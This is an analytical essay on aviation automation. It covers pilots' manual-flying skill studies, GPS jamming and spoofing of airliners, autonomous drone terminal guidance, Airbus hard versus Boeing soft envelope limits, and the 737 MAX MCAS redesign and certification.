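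Seven of the captains and two of the first officers strayed further from the beam than a licence test allows. The captains' typical error was more than twice as large as the first officers'. But the captains were also 20 years older on average, had left flight school 20 years earlier, and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of practice from these other differences.

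Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) addressed part of this problem by testing 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted accuracy best, and long-haul pilots were less accurate. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school.

The comparison does not establish the claim in the study's subtitle that automation "erodes" these skills. Short-haul pilots use autopilots too. The long-haul pilots landed less often, and would have had few landings to practise on even in an aircraft with no automation. None of these three studies tested the same pilots years apart, so their evidence of a decline comes from differences between people.

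### Navigation and diagnosis

To fly without automation, a pilot has to keep the instrument needles centred, know where the aircraft is, remember what comes next, and notice when an instrument is wrong. In a 1971 experiment, pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their skill at scanning instruments and moving the controls, but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of a flight.

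In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same split among pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. While descending towards the airport with the autopilot on, they strayed more than 10 knots from four of 48 assigned speeds. Flying by hand with no guidance, they strayed that far from seven. They missed one assigned altitude with the autopilot on and five by hand. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with 16 pilots a real difference could easily go undetected. The pilots did worse in the busy climb after an abandoned landing, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds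 in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

This conflicts with the German results less than it seems to, because Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck and colleagues measured every small deviation. Pilots can become less precise and still rarely make an error large enough to matter.

The 747 pilots had much more trouble navigating by radio beacons without the flight management computer. Four of the 16 did not set the correct course for the final approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made none of the errors the experimenters counted. None of the pilots ever practised this kind of navigation, and they would rarely need it.

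The instrument failures matter more here. The experimenters switched off the alerts that would normally identify a fault, and then gave each pilot three.

| Fault | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator was wrong | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 strayed from their heading |
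| Every airspeed display was wrong | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots said aloud that something was wrong, but they had difficulty after that. In the first two cases, another instrument in the cockpit was correct, but about a third of the pilots did not appear to look at it. All five who failed to check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude.

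The airspeed fault resembles the one on flight 447. When the stall warning first went off, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose, unlike the Air France co-pilot, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots solved the problem after one or two stall warnings, while the rest had between four and 13. So the immediate response was usually sound, but working out what was wrong took much longer.

The experimenters also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the computer navigates and lose them if they drift off. That may be right, but less attentive pilots would make more errors and set off more warnings even if they hadn't lost any skill.

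Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings at their airline handled the failures no better than the others. The experimenters suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults. This fits Landman's finding that varied practice prepared pilots better for a failure they had not met before.

### Advice to fly by hand

A US working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots reported on flight deck automation in 2013. It found weaknesses in manual flying, including recovering from stalls and taking over after the automation disconnects. It also found that pilots sometimes relied too heavily on automation and were reluctant to intervene. But it concluded that pilots regularly deal with malfunctions and other threats before these cause harm, and that aviation safety depends on this.

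In January 2013 the FAA asked airlines to encourage hand-flying on ordinary flights when conditions allowed, and EASA issued similar advice that year. In 2022 the FAA published broader guidance on managing the flight path, which treats hand-flying, monitoring and the use of automation as parts of one job. This guidance is voluntary, but a US rule with a compliance deadline of March 2019 requires airlines to give pilots simulator practice in hand-flying without reliable airspeed and in recovering from a full stall.

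A reasonable argument for leaving the autopilot on is that practising with passengers on board takes a small risk now for a benefit that may never be needed. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to hand-fly an approach to East Midlands airport in fairly good weather. They had not selected the right mode, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend and they ended up slightly high. They switched the flight director off and continued by hand, but the pilot let the speed fall too far, landed heavily and struck the tail on the runway. The autopilot would probably have flown a better approach. But the attempt to practise revealed that the pilot could not correct a small error in good conditions, and so was poorly prepared for a real failure.

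Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots also avoid hand-flying because they do not want to trigger alerts in their airline's monitoring software. The software checks flight recordings for unusual speeds, angles and rates of descent. An airline can therefore permit hand-flying in its manual and still discourage it in practice. Pilots need the authority to hand-fly as much as the skill, so they need to know that a slightly untidy approach will not count against them.

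Halldale also says simulator training alone is not enough, and cites an analysis at one large airline in which 30 per cent of pilots moved the rudder back and forth excessively after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. "Crisis" is a strong word for this evidence, because the survey relies on what pilots say about themselves and the rudder figure comes from one airline. We also can't tell from that figure whether pilots have got worse without a comparable one from 20 or 30 years ago.

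### Falling accident rates

Fatal accidents per flight fell steeply over the decades in which automation spread through airliners. If automation had badly damaged pilots' ability to fly, one might expect the rate to have risen. Some of the improvement came from better engines, weather forecasting, training and air traffic control, but automation clearly contributed too. Autopilots fly accurately for hours without tiring, and envelope protection stops many mistakes before they become dangerous.

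The accident rate can fall even while pilots' skills decline. In a hypothetical example, pilots of older aircraft face 1,000 difficult situations in every million flights and mishandle one in 1,000 of them, which causes one accident. Pilots of newer aircraft face only 50 such situations in every million flights but mishandle one in 200, which causes one accident in every four million flights. The accident rate is then a quarter of what it was, even though pilots are five times as likely to mishandle a difficult situation.

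Accident reports cannot separate these two effects. They describe failures in detail but leave out successes, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. They also cannot show a trend in skill by themselves. Pilots stalled and mishandled aircraft long before autopilots were common, and an investigator who finds poor hand-flying today cannot measure how well the same pilot would have flown with more practice.

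The 13 flights that the BEA studied all ended safely, so including them makes losing the aircraft look less likely than the crash alone would suggest, but they do not give a reliable failure rate either. Even if one crew in five lost the aircraft after such a fault, the chance of 13 safe outcomes in a row would be about one in 18. Adding flight 447 to get a rate of one in 14 would also be wrong, because investigators looked for the other flights after the crash and could use only those with enough data.

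Good outcomes can also mislead the people responsible for safety. Airbus, Air France and the authorities knew before the accident that pitot tubes were icing up. They exchanged technical information and replaced some tubes. But they considered the remaining risk under control, because there was already a procedure for losing airspeed readings and no crew had strayed far from its flight path. They did not notice that crews were not using the procedure.

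## What happens when an enemy supplies the false data or cuts the link?

Armed forces near war zones deliberately disrupt satellite navigation, and the effects can last for the rest of an airliner's flight. Airliners are mostly not the intended targets. In 2024, OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people who run international flights, brought together 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials to study the problem. The group found no case of a direct attack on a civil aircraft, according to its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024).

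### Jamming and spoofing

A satellite navigation receiver times radio signals from several satellites, such as those of the American GPS. Each signal carries the satellite's position and the time the signal left, so the receiver can calculate its distance from the satellite using the delay. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a timing error of ten microseconds changes the calculated distance by about three kilometres. With four satellites, the receiver can solve for four unknowns: its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Because it calculates position and time together, false signals can corrupt both.

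Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft. Jamming drowns them in noise, so the receiver stops giving a position. Spoofing sends counterfeit signals that the receiver accepts as genuine, so it reports a false position, time or date as valid. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) treats spoofing as the greater risk, because crews usually notice jamming at once but may take longer to detect a false position. No cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing.

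A second GPS receiver doesn't help much, because both pick up the same counterfeit signals, a common-cause failure that voting cannot expose.

### A false position inside an airliner

The flight management computer uses the position to guide the autopilot along the route. If the false position is four miles left of the aircraft's true one, the autopilot turns right to get back on course and settles four miles right of the route, while the map shows the aircraft on it.

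The false time reaches the aircraft's clock, which timestamps the text messages that pilots and controllers exchange by data link. If the timestamp differs from the time on the ground, the ground system may end the connection, and the crew has to go back to voice radio.

False GPS data can corrupt the position given by an aircraft's inertial reference system, even though the system can work without outside signals. It measures the aircraft's accelerations and rotations and adds them up from a known starting point. Small errors add up too, so the position typically drifts by a mile or so an hour, and many modern aircraft use GPS to correct it. Honeywell, which makes such equipment, explains that newer hybrid systems resist a false position at first and show the crew that the two sources are diverging, but eventually follow it. Older ones follow it immediately. Both still calculate a purely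 inertial position, which drifts but is not affected by spoofing unless the aircraft sets its starting point at an airport inside a spoofed area, where the system may take that starting point from GPS.

The ground-proximity warning system has two parts. The basic part uses the radio altimeter and detects only the ground below. The enhanced part compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, so it can warn of a mountain ahead. If that position is false, the enhanced part may warn the crew to pull up when no mountain is ahead, or fail to warn them of a real one.

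### A spoofed approach to Bacău

On the night of 1 December 2025, a Dan Air Airbus A319 from London Luton was descending towards Bacău in Romania. The crew received several messages that both GPS receivers had failed, but the navigation system still rated its position as highly accurate. The aircraft was about four nautical miles to the right of the radio beam that leads to the runway, according to the Romanian notification in BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*. As the crew tried to return to the beam, the terrain warning sounded. They climbed to 11,000 feet, asked controllers for headings, and landed safely.

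Ten minutes before the warning, controllers gave the crew independent radar data that put the aircraft about 3.5 miles from the position shown in the cockpit. Deșteptarea's *Serious Incident Involving Dan Air Airbus A319 During Approach to Bacău* reports this in its summary of the airline's own investigation. The airline blamed spoofing, but also cited fatigue, the workload of a captain's check flight, great trust in GPS, and confirmation bias, since the aircraft seemed to be behaving normally. No official notice had warned of interference in the area. An airline has an interest in finding an outside cause, and Romania's investigators opened a separate inquiry.

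The BEA's summary lists proximity to the ground alongside the alarm, so the warning may well have been right. A crew that had learned to ignore such warnings could have kept descending.

### Learning to ignore "Pull up"

Pilots train to obey a terrain warning at once, because checking it first could use up the seconds they need to clear a hill. If the warning is false, obeying it can bring them too close to another aircraft. In June 2024 an airliner cruising at 37,000 feet, about 8,000 feet above the summit of Everest, received a terrain warning and climbed without clearance while another aircraft approached from the opposite direction at 38,000 feet. The airliner reached 37,400 feet before descending, which left 600 feet of vertical separation instead of the required 1,000. CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers, describes this case in its guide *Global Navigation Satellite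 System Interference* (2026) and considers such climbs the most serious effect of interference on air traffic control. A terrain warning also takes priority over collision alerts, so a false one can suppress a true alert about another aircraft.

Other crews have judged the warning false and ignored it. In July 2025 a Boeing 737 freighter was descending through about 8,500 feet over the Mediterranean, 60 miles from Tel Aviv, when both GPS receivers failed and the system sounded a "Pull up" warning. AeroInside's *Supernova B738 near Tel Aviv on Jul 27th 2025* (2025) reports that the captain decided to continue. Over open sea at that height, this was reasonable. But every false warning that a crew correctly ignores makes the next one easier to ignore, and the next one may come at night among hills.

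OPSGROUP's workgroup named this as its greatest safety concern. It called the number of false alerts "astounding" and feared that they could undo decades of work on preventing crashes into terrain. Its crew guidance suggests that pilots switch off the look-ahead function at cruising altitude if their airline allows it. That is sensible where no terrain can be in the way, but the pilots have to remember to switch it on again. The guidance tells crews to set the reminder for a place on the route rather than a time, because the clock may be wrong.

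Under the guidance, crews near the ground have to distinguish the two kinds of warning. They should always obey the basic ones, which do not use GPS, and agree before the approach how they will respond to the enhanced ones. The distinction is hard to make with only a few seconds to react, especially since both kinds can use the words "pull up". Following the guidance also loses some of the benefit of the enhanced system, which exists because the basic one often detects rising ground too late.

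A receiver can keep false data after the aircraft leaves the spoofed area, even if it appears to work normally, and sometimes only a full reset on the ground clears it. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover, according to the *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association. A crew that encounters spoofing in cruise may get a false warning hours later, on approach in another country.

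Regulators are less alarmed than the workgroup. In July 2026, EASA decided that the evidence did not yet amount to an unsafe condition requiring mandatory action. Its *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) stresses that the aircraft remains fully controllable, which is true and distinguishes these events from the MAX accidents. But a crew can still fly a fully controllable aircraft into a hill, and the weakened warning system is meant to prevent that kind of accident.

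### How often it happens

Aviation bodies count different things, so their figures cannot be added into one total. OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) counts spoofed flights, while CANSO counts reports filed by controllers in one region near a conflict zone. IATA (2026) publishes trends in airlines' incident reports and also collects data that aircraft record automatically. EASA (2026) lists regions where an unusual share of aircraft broadcast poor-quality positions.

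| Source | What it counts | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSGROUP | Spoofed flights worldwide | 41,000 from 15 July to 15 August 2024 | Leaves out jamming |
| CANSO | Jamming and spoofing reports in one region | 2,653 in 2024, of which 799 were spoofing | Misses unreported events |
| IATA, aircraft data | Losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights | 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025 (provisional) | Does not identify spoofing |
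| IATA, incident reports | Change from 2023 to 2025 | Jamming up 67%, spoofing up 193% | Depends on who reports |
| EASA | Main affected regions | 49 in the 30 days to 25 November 2026 | Does not show effects on flights |

In IATA's data, reported jamming rose by 67 per cent from 2023 to 2025, while recorded signal losses rose by 43 per cent, from 39.9 to 57.1 per 1,000 flights. Growth in air traffic explains part of the difference, and crews may also have become more willing to report jamming. European guidance now lets airlines leave harmless jamming unreported to save work, so reports could soon fall even if jamming does not.

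Most encounters have mild effects. Of the 2,653 reports in CANSO's region, 513 involved aircraft that needed headings from a controller because they could not navigate on their own. Thirty-two reports involved a ground-proximity warning, nine an uncoordinated climb, and one a loss of required separation. That is about one uncoordinated climb for every 300 reports, though crews are probably more likely to report dramatic events than dull ones.

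### Defences and what they cost

The receiver itself can reject a position that would require an impossible speed, such as the 21,600 knots implied by a jump of 60 nautical miles in ten seconds. This check catches sudden jumps but not a false position that stays plausible. Receivers that use several satellite systems and frequencies are harder to disrupt, but IATA warns that they cost more and may still fail against jamming across the whole frequency range. Satellites could also sign their signals with a code that proves their origin. This would expose counterfeit signals but could not restore jammed ones, and aviation would first need new standards and receivers.

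Inertial navigation works anywhere, but it drifts. Ground radio beacons don't drift, but they cost money and are sparse in some of the areas where spoofing is common. Under European rules, many airports may stop relying on the basic instrument landing system after June 2030. Regional airlines want to keep it longer because of the interference, according to ERA's *Performance Based Navigation Implementing Regulation*. Pilots must also know how to use beacons, and the Boeing 747 pilots in Casner's experiment had a lot of trouble with them.

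Backup navigation systems can depend on satellites in ways that few people notice. Some flight management computers use the GPS position to choose which ground beacons to tune. In August 2026, a French Bee Airbus A350 encountered jamming over the Red Sea. During its later descent to Réunion, the crew saw errors in the distances measured from ground beacons, and they landed by eye. The investigation in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A350 registered F-HMIX operated by French Bee* is still open, so the link between the jamming and the errors is unproven.

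Radar gives controllers an independent view of an aircraft, as it did at Bacău, but some radars set their clocks by satellite signals. In August 2024, every target on the screens of one sector in CANSO's region jumped back to an earlier position for about five seconds, and two disappeared. Interference had affected the clocks of three of the five radars. Engineers disconnected the satellite antennas and set the radars' internal clocks using another time source.

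Crew procedures are the cheapest defence to introduce, but they add to the pilots' work. OPSGROUP suggests starting about 45 minutes before the expected interference. The crew stops the flight management computer from using GPS, sets the clock to run on its own, synchronises a wristwatch, and plans a route along ground beacons. Later it has to reverse all these settings. Even with these precautions, the terrain warning and the weather radar still receive the false position by another path. EASA's revised bulletin gives pilots a standard phrase, "GNSS pull up" (GNSS is the general name for satellite navigation), so that controllers know at once why an aircraft is climbing and can move others out of its way.

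These defences also need a controller who understands the problem. On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 lost GPS and then received spoofed signals on its way from Baku to Grozny, where there was dense fog. The crew asked for headings to an approach that used a ground beacon. They received a false terrain warning and abandoned an unstable first approach. When they asked to try again, the controller told them to expect a satellite-based approach, although they had reported losing both GPS receivers. They turned back. As the aircraft left the area, a missile struck it and damaged its controls. The aircraft crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. The missile caused the crash, but the fog and the interference had made it harder for the crew to land before the strike.

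### Drones that lose their operator

Armed forces aim much of this interference at weapons, and they also try to cut the link between small attack drones and their operators. On both sides of the war in Ukraine, operators steer explosive drones into targets by watching video from a nose camera. Radio carries the video to the operator and the steering commands back to the drone. If jamming blocks either signal, the operator can no longer aim. Operators often lose the link in the last few hundred metres, because vehicles and positions have their own jammers and a low-flying drone easily loses its line of sight to the operator.

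Designers have three main responses to jamming. The first is to have the drone abort, by landing or flying home, which spares bystanders but usually means the attack fails. The second is to send video and commands through a thin optical fibre that the drone trails behind it, which leaves no radio link to jam. Russia began using fibre-guided drones in quantity in 2024, and Ukraine followed. A person stays in control until impact, but the spool adds weight, and the fibre limits range and manoeuvres and can snag or break. The third is to have the drone finish the attack by itself.

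A drone that loses its link can finish an attack alone in two very different ways. In terminal guidance, the operator picks a target on the screen, and software follows its image for the rest of the flight if the link fails. The operator may then be unable to call the drone off if a civilian walks into view or the software starts following the wrong vehicle. In onboard target selection, the software searches an area and chooses what to attack. A drone that does this without further human action is an autonomous weapon system. Onboard target selection becomes attractive where jamming cuts the link before the operator has seen any target.

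*Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to help its drones hit targets* (Hunder, 2024), a Reuters report, is good evidence that terminal guidance is in use. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister told Reuters that the country was using dozens of domestic systems that let drones reach targets in jammed areas without a pilot. An official at Brave1, the state's defence technology programme, said most piloted drone units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent. He expected the hit rate to be about 80 per cent with AI.

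The first figures come from experience, but the 80 per cent was a forecast by someone whose job is to promote such technology. Still, the potential savings explain the pressure on designers. At a hit rate of 10 per cent, an army uses an average of ten drones for each hit, and at 80 per cent it uses 1.25. Even half that improvement would save many drones and expose fewer operators to return fire. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports a similar gain from autonomous final guidance but treats fully autonomous warfare as a future goal.

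The evidence that drones have chosen their own human targets is weaker. Hambling (2023) reported in New Scientist's *Ukrainian AI attack drones may be killing without human oversight* that the Ukrainian company Saker claimed its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. A manufacturer gains from such a claim, and outsiders can hardly test it, because video of a strike looks the same whether a person or a program picked the target. They would need the drone's software logs or its crew's testimony to find out.

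Supporters of terminal guidance can fairly compare it with older missiles that nobody can recall after launch. The operator has seen a particular target and decided to attack it, and only seconds pass before impact. When the drone selects its own target, the last human decision covers an area, a period and a list of target types, and the people inside that area may change after the drone has left. Jamming removes the operator's override in both cases, but when the drone selects the target, it also prevents the operator from seeing what the weapon is about to hit. Whether such a broad decision leaves enough human control is a matter for the rules on autonomous weapons.

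## Should a pilot always be able to overrule the aircraft?

Jamming takes away an override that a drone's designers meant the operator to have, but the designers of some airliners deliberately withhold part of the pilot's override. Airbus and Boeing both build fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers turn the pilot's movements of the stick or column into electrical commands to the control surfaces. Both also use envelope protection, software that keeps an aircraft within set limits of angle, speed or load, but their limits work differently.

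Airbus uses hard limits, which a pilot cannot exceed while the flight controls are in their normal mode. Boeing uses soft limits on the 777, 787 and 747-8. Warnings sound and the controls get heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but the aviation magazine Airways notes that in an emergency a pilot can push past it and take the aircraft beyond its design limits.

### Hard limits in numbers

On the Airbus A350, the computers keep the nose between 30° above the horizon and 15° below it, and the bank angle within 67°. They also limit the load factor, the lift divided by the aircraft's weight, to 2.5. In a level turn, the load factor is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle. It reaches 2.5 at about 66°, so the bank limit roughly matches the load limit.

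US rules had no standard for a system that limits how hard a pilot can pull up, so the FAA wrote one for the A350. Its main concern was that the limit should not be too tight. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) required that pilots be able to reach at least 2.5 g with the flaps retracted and 2 g with them extended. The agency acknowledged that pilots of conventional aircraft can often pull beyond the design load, and that some were used to having this reserve for avoiding a collision or recovering from an upset. But it saw no safety reason to forbid the limit, and it thought pilots might use the full travel of the stick more freely if they knew the computers would protect the structure.

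Airbus says its protections survive any single system failure, though several failures together can remove some or all of them. Airbus (2023) also attributes an 89 per cent reduction in in-flight loss-of-control accidents to aircraft with envelope protection. Some of that reduction may have other causes, because newer aircraft also have better displays and engines, and their crews are better trained. Even if protection deserves much of the credit, the figure isn't evidence that hard limits are safer than soft ones, because Airbus counts the 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the protected aircraft.

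### The argument over an extra half g

*Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) describes a dispute between Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked for the main US pilots' union, and John Lauber, Airbus's head of safety in Washington. Designers give an airliner's structure a 50 per cent margin over its design load, so an airliner designed for 2.5 g should hold together up to about 3.8 g. Rogers wanted pilots to be able to use that margin. He argued that excessive load may damage an aircraft, but that its integrity "is more severely compromised by terrain impact". He proposed a button on the sidestick that would allow 3 g at the first press and 3.5 g at the second.

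Lauber replied that another half g could take a pilot from the edge of a stall into a full one, and that nobody had the data to write a procedure or design training for such a button. Airline pilots can spend a whole career rarely exceeding 1.25 g. With hard limits, a pilot who sees the ground ahead can pull the stick all the way back without judging how much is safe. The computers then hold the best angle of attack, retract the speed brakes and apply take-off thrust.

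Who is right depends partly on speed. The load at which a wing stalls grows with the square of the speed. At one and a half times its level-flight stall speed, an aircraft can reach only 2.25 g before the wing stalls, so the 2.5 g limit makes no difference. An aircraft on approach is usually too slow to reach 2.5 g, so Rogers's button would be useless there, but stall protection would help.

At high speed the extra load would be useful. Suppose an airliner is descending at 20° and 300 knots when the pilot sees the ground. In a simplified calculation that assumes the full load is available at once, the airliner loses about 98 metres before levelling off at 2.5 g and about 73 metres at 3 g. But if the pilot hesitates for half a second before pulling, the aircraft loses about another 26 metres, slightly more than the extra half g would save. So a hard limit could reduce the total height lost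 if it makes pilots pull sooner.

Rogers's side pointed to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that went out of control over the Pacific in 1985. An engine had lost power, the autopilot compensated until it ran out of authority and disconnected, and the aircraft rolled over and fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 feet in two minutes. The crew pulled more than 5 g while recovering, which tore off large parts of the tail, but they were able to land in San Francisco. Lauber answered that an Airbus would have given up altitude to keep its speed well before the upset. The case shows that an aircraft can survive far more than its design load, but the crew still had 9,000 feet below them when they recovered, so they may not have needed to pull 5 g.

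### When the limit relies on false data

The FAA recognises that envelope protection can also restrict manoeuvrability and make an aircraft behave in unfamiliar ways. On Qantas flight 72 and Lufthansa flight 1829, the protection pushed the nose down because of false angle-of-attack data. Airbus's assurance that the protections survive a single failure would not have helped, because neither flight had lost them.

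A soft limit fed with the same data would also have interfered, with warnings and heavier controls, but the pilot could have pushed past it. Evans reports that the 777 also has a single guarded switch that gives the pilot direct control. Airbus has no equivalent, so its crews can turn off the protections only indirectly, for example by switching off air data units. The Lufthansa crew took most of an hour to work that out.

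Soft limits allow more human error, though. On Air France flight 447, which had lost its stall protection, the co-pilot pulled the aircraft into a stall. Working protection with correct data would have stopped him. Such protection also means that pilots have little experience of stall warnings. In special conditions for a long-range version of the A321, the FAA reasoned that an aircraft needs no stall warning in normal flight if it cannot stall there.

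Hard limits are easier to justify when the crew can turn them off quickly and knows how. A clearly marked switch would make that possible, but it would also let pilots turn off limits they wrongly distrust.

### Limiting the machine on the 737 MAX

After the two MAX accidents, Boeing and the FAA limited the automation instead of the pilot. Boeing kept MCAS, which the MAX still needs to meet the rules on control forces, but changed when and how far it can move the stabiliser.

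| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack data | One vane | Both vanes; no activation if they differ by more than 5.5° |
| Trigger | Measured angle above a threshold | Angle must rise from below the threshold to above it, with the flaps up and the pilot flying by hand |
| Repetition | Could act again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming | At most 2.5° of movement in total until the angle has fallen again |
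| Overall limit | Ignored how far the stabiliser had already moved | Stops while the elevators can still control the nose |

Either of the first two changes would have kept MCAS from acting on the Ethiopian flight. Its two vanes were about 60° apart, and the false reading was already high when the flaps came up. On the Lion Air aircraft the vanes differed by about 20°, nearly four times the new threshold.

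According to the FAA, Boeing chose a threshold of 5.5° to allow for sensor tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A smaller threshold would switch MCAS off when nothing was wrong, while a larger one would let more false readings through. A vane that is off by 5° can still pass, but the limits on repetition and total movement still apply, because they do not depend on detecting the fault.

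When the angle-of-attack vanes disagree, MCAS stops working. The crew sees an alert that the speed trim system, which includes MCAS, has failed, but does not have to act. The control column will then be lighter near a stall, but airliners seldom fly that close to one. Switching a function off is a good response to doubtful data only if the aircraft can manage without it for the rest of the flight.

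The FAA also changed what it expected of crews. After the Lion Air crash, it concluded from the aircraft's previous flight, whose crew had landed safely, that an average crew could identify the problem and handle it with existing procedures. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later. For the redesign, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew performs an emergency procedure.

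Boeing also applied this principle beyond MCAS. When Boeing and the FAA reviewed the whole trim system, they found that a very unlikely fault in a flight control computer, possibly in a single chip, could move the stabiliser and would need a timely response from the pilots. Boeing made the two computers check each other's trim commands and shut down false ones, which is close to Bainbridge's remedy for fast failures.

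Pilots kept their trim switches and cutout switches in the redesigned Boeing 737 MAX, so the redesign did not reduce their power to overrule the aircraft. They still have to fly it, read the alerts and find the right checklist. Boeing added or revised eight procedures, and the FAA had airline crews and Boeing pilots test the changes in a simulator. The FAA also required US airline pilots to complete special training before flying the MAX again.

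### Finding the bad vane and silencing the warning

A later change, which Boeing calls the enhanced angle-of-attack system, helps to identify which of two disagreeing vanes is wrong by checking each against what it should do at different stages of flight. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes three of its five checks:

- As the aircraft lifts off, the vane should swing briefly to a high angle.
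- Once the aircraft has gained enough speed, the vane should read near zero.
- After a collision with a bird, a vane may swing to a very high angle and lose the electric current to its heater.

If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots' displays show which vane has failed. The Lion Air vane, with its constant error, might have passed the first check but should have failed the second. The third check looks for damage similar to what the French investigators believed had occurred on the Ethiopian aircraft.

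US law calls for a "synthetic" enhanced system. Engineers normally use "synthetic" for a value calculated from other measurements, which would give the crew something close to a third sensor. Boeing instead describes checks and default values. These can remove a bad reading, but a default value is not a measurement of the wing's angle to the airflow.

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation, and say the new checks would have caught every vane failure they found. This is strong evidence that the checks catch known kinds of failure, but weaker evidence that they would catch new ones, because the engineers designed the checks around how vanes were known to behave.

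The second addition is a switch that lets pilots turn off the stick shaker. Canada's regulator demanded it before letting the MAX fly again, because the shaker's constant noise and vibration make the plane harder to fly safely. A Boeing engineer describes the switch as a backup for a fault that gets past the new checks. On the accident flights, it would have removed one of several distractions but would not have stopped MCAS. A crew that mistakes a true stall warning for a false one could also silence it, though the display that identifies the failed vane should make that mistake less likely.

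The FAA certified the smallest MAX, the 737-7, on 3 August 2026 and the largest, the 737-10, on 20 October. KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that Boeing expects to deliver the first 737-10 in 2027. The second approval triggered two legal deadlines, described in the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). From October 2027, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to a MAX unless its design includes both the new angle-of-attack system and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. From October 2029, US law prohibits anyone from operating a MAX without them. Boeing must pay for the changes, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. Until October 2029, passengers may still fly on a MAX that has the redesigned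 MCAS but not the later additions.

### What US certification now requires

In December 2020, after the MAX accidents, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act calls for safety assessments of significant design changes to consider how a single failure affects the whole aircraft and how long pilots realistically take to respond. Boeing's original analysis of MCAS was weak on both points. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that can operate safety-critical controls without a pilot's command. In 2024 the FAA also tightened its general rules on system safety, particularly for latent failures, which stay hidden until another fault makes them dangerous.

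The 737-10 is the first airliner certified under all the Act's requirements, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). Much of the certification work is analysis rather than flying. Boeing announced on 28 July, in *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026), that it had finished the planned flight tests but only 32 per cent of the system safety assessments. The FAA approved the aircraft 12 weeks later, which is quick, but the percentage does not show how close the unfinished assessments were to completion.

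Stricter analysis has also changed the rating of old equipment. The 737 has a computer that provides stall warnings and damps side-to-side swings of the nose. Boeing had always certified its software to the standard for equipment whose failure would be "hazardous". During work on the 737-7, Boeing and the FAA decided that it should meet the standard for "catastrophic" failures. FlightGlobal's *Boeing needs another regulatory exemption prior to 737 Max 7 and 10* reports that Boeing asked in January 2025 for an exemption until the end of October 2028. Boeing argued that the computer had a good record over 250 million flight hours and that waiting would delay the angle-of-attack improvements. Delaying a safety improvement is a drawback, but a long service record is limited evidence about a very rare fault like the one behind the Qantas accident.

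Congress relaxed one of its own reforms. The 2020 Act required a modern crew-alerting system, which ranks warnings by urgency, helps pilots respond and lets them suppress false ones. According to Airways' *Boeing 737-10 Faces Critical Certification Deadline*, the 737 was the only Boeing model that did not comply. Boeing and its customers wanted to avoid a major redesign and separate pilot training, while Senator Maria Cantwell, who helped draft the reform, saw a risk in fleets with two alerting systems. Shepardson and Catchpole report in *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker* that Congress waived the requirement for the 737-7 and 737-10. In the same part of the law, Congress added the angle-of-attack system and the way to shut off warnings.

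The waiver has a reasonable defence, since a pilot who moves between similar aircraft with different alerts may confuse them. But the MAX crews faced several alerts at once, and a system that ranks them might have helped. The additions help when an angle-of-attack vane fails, but they do not rank the alerts from every other fault. The FAA (2026) did require some updates to the 737-7's alerting before approving it.

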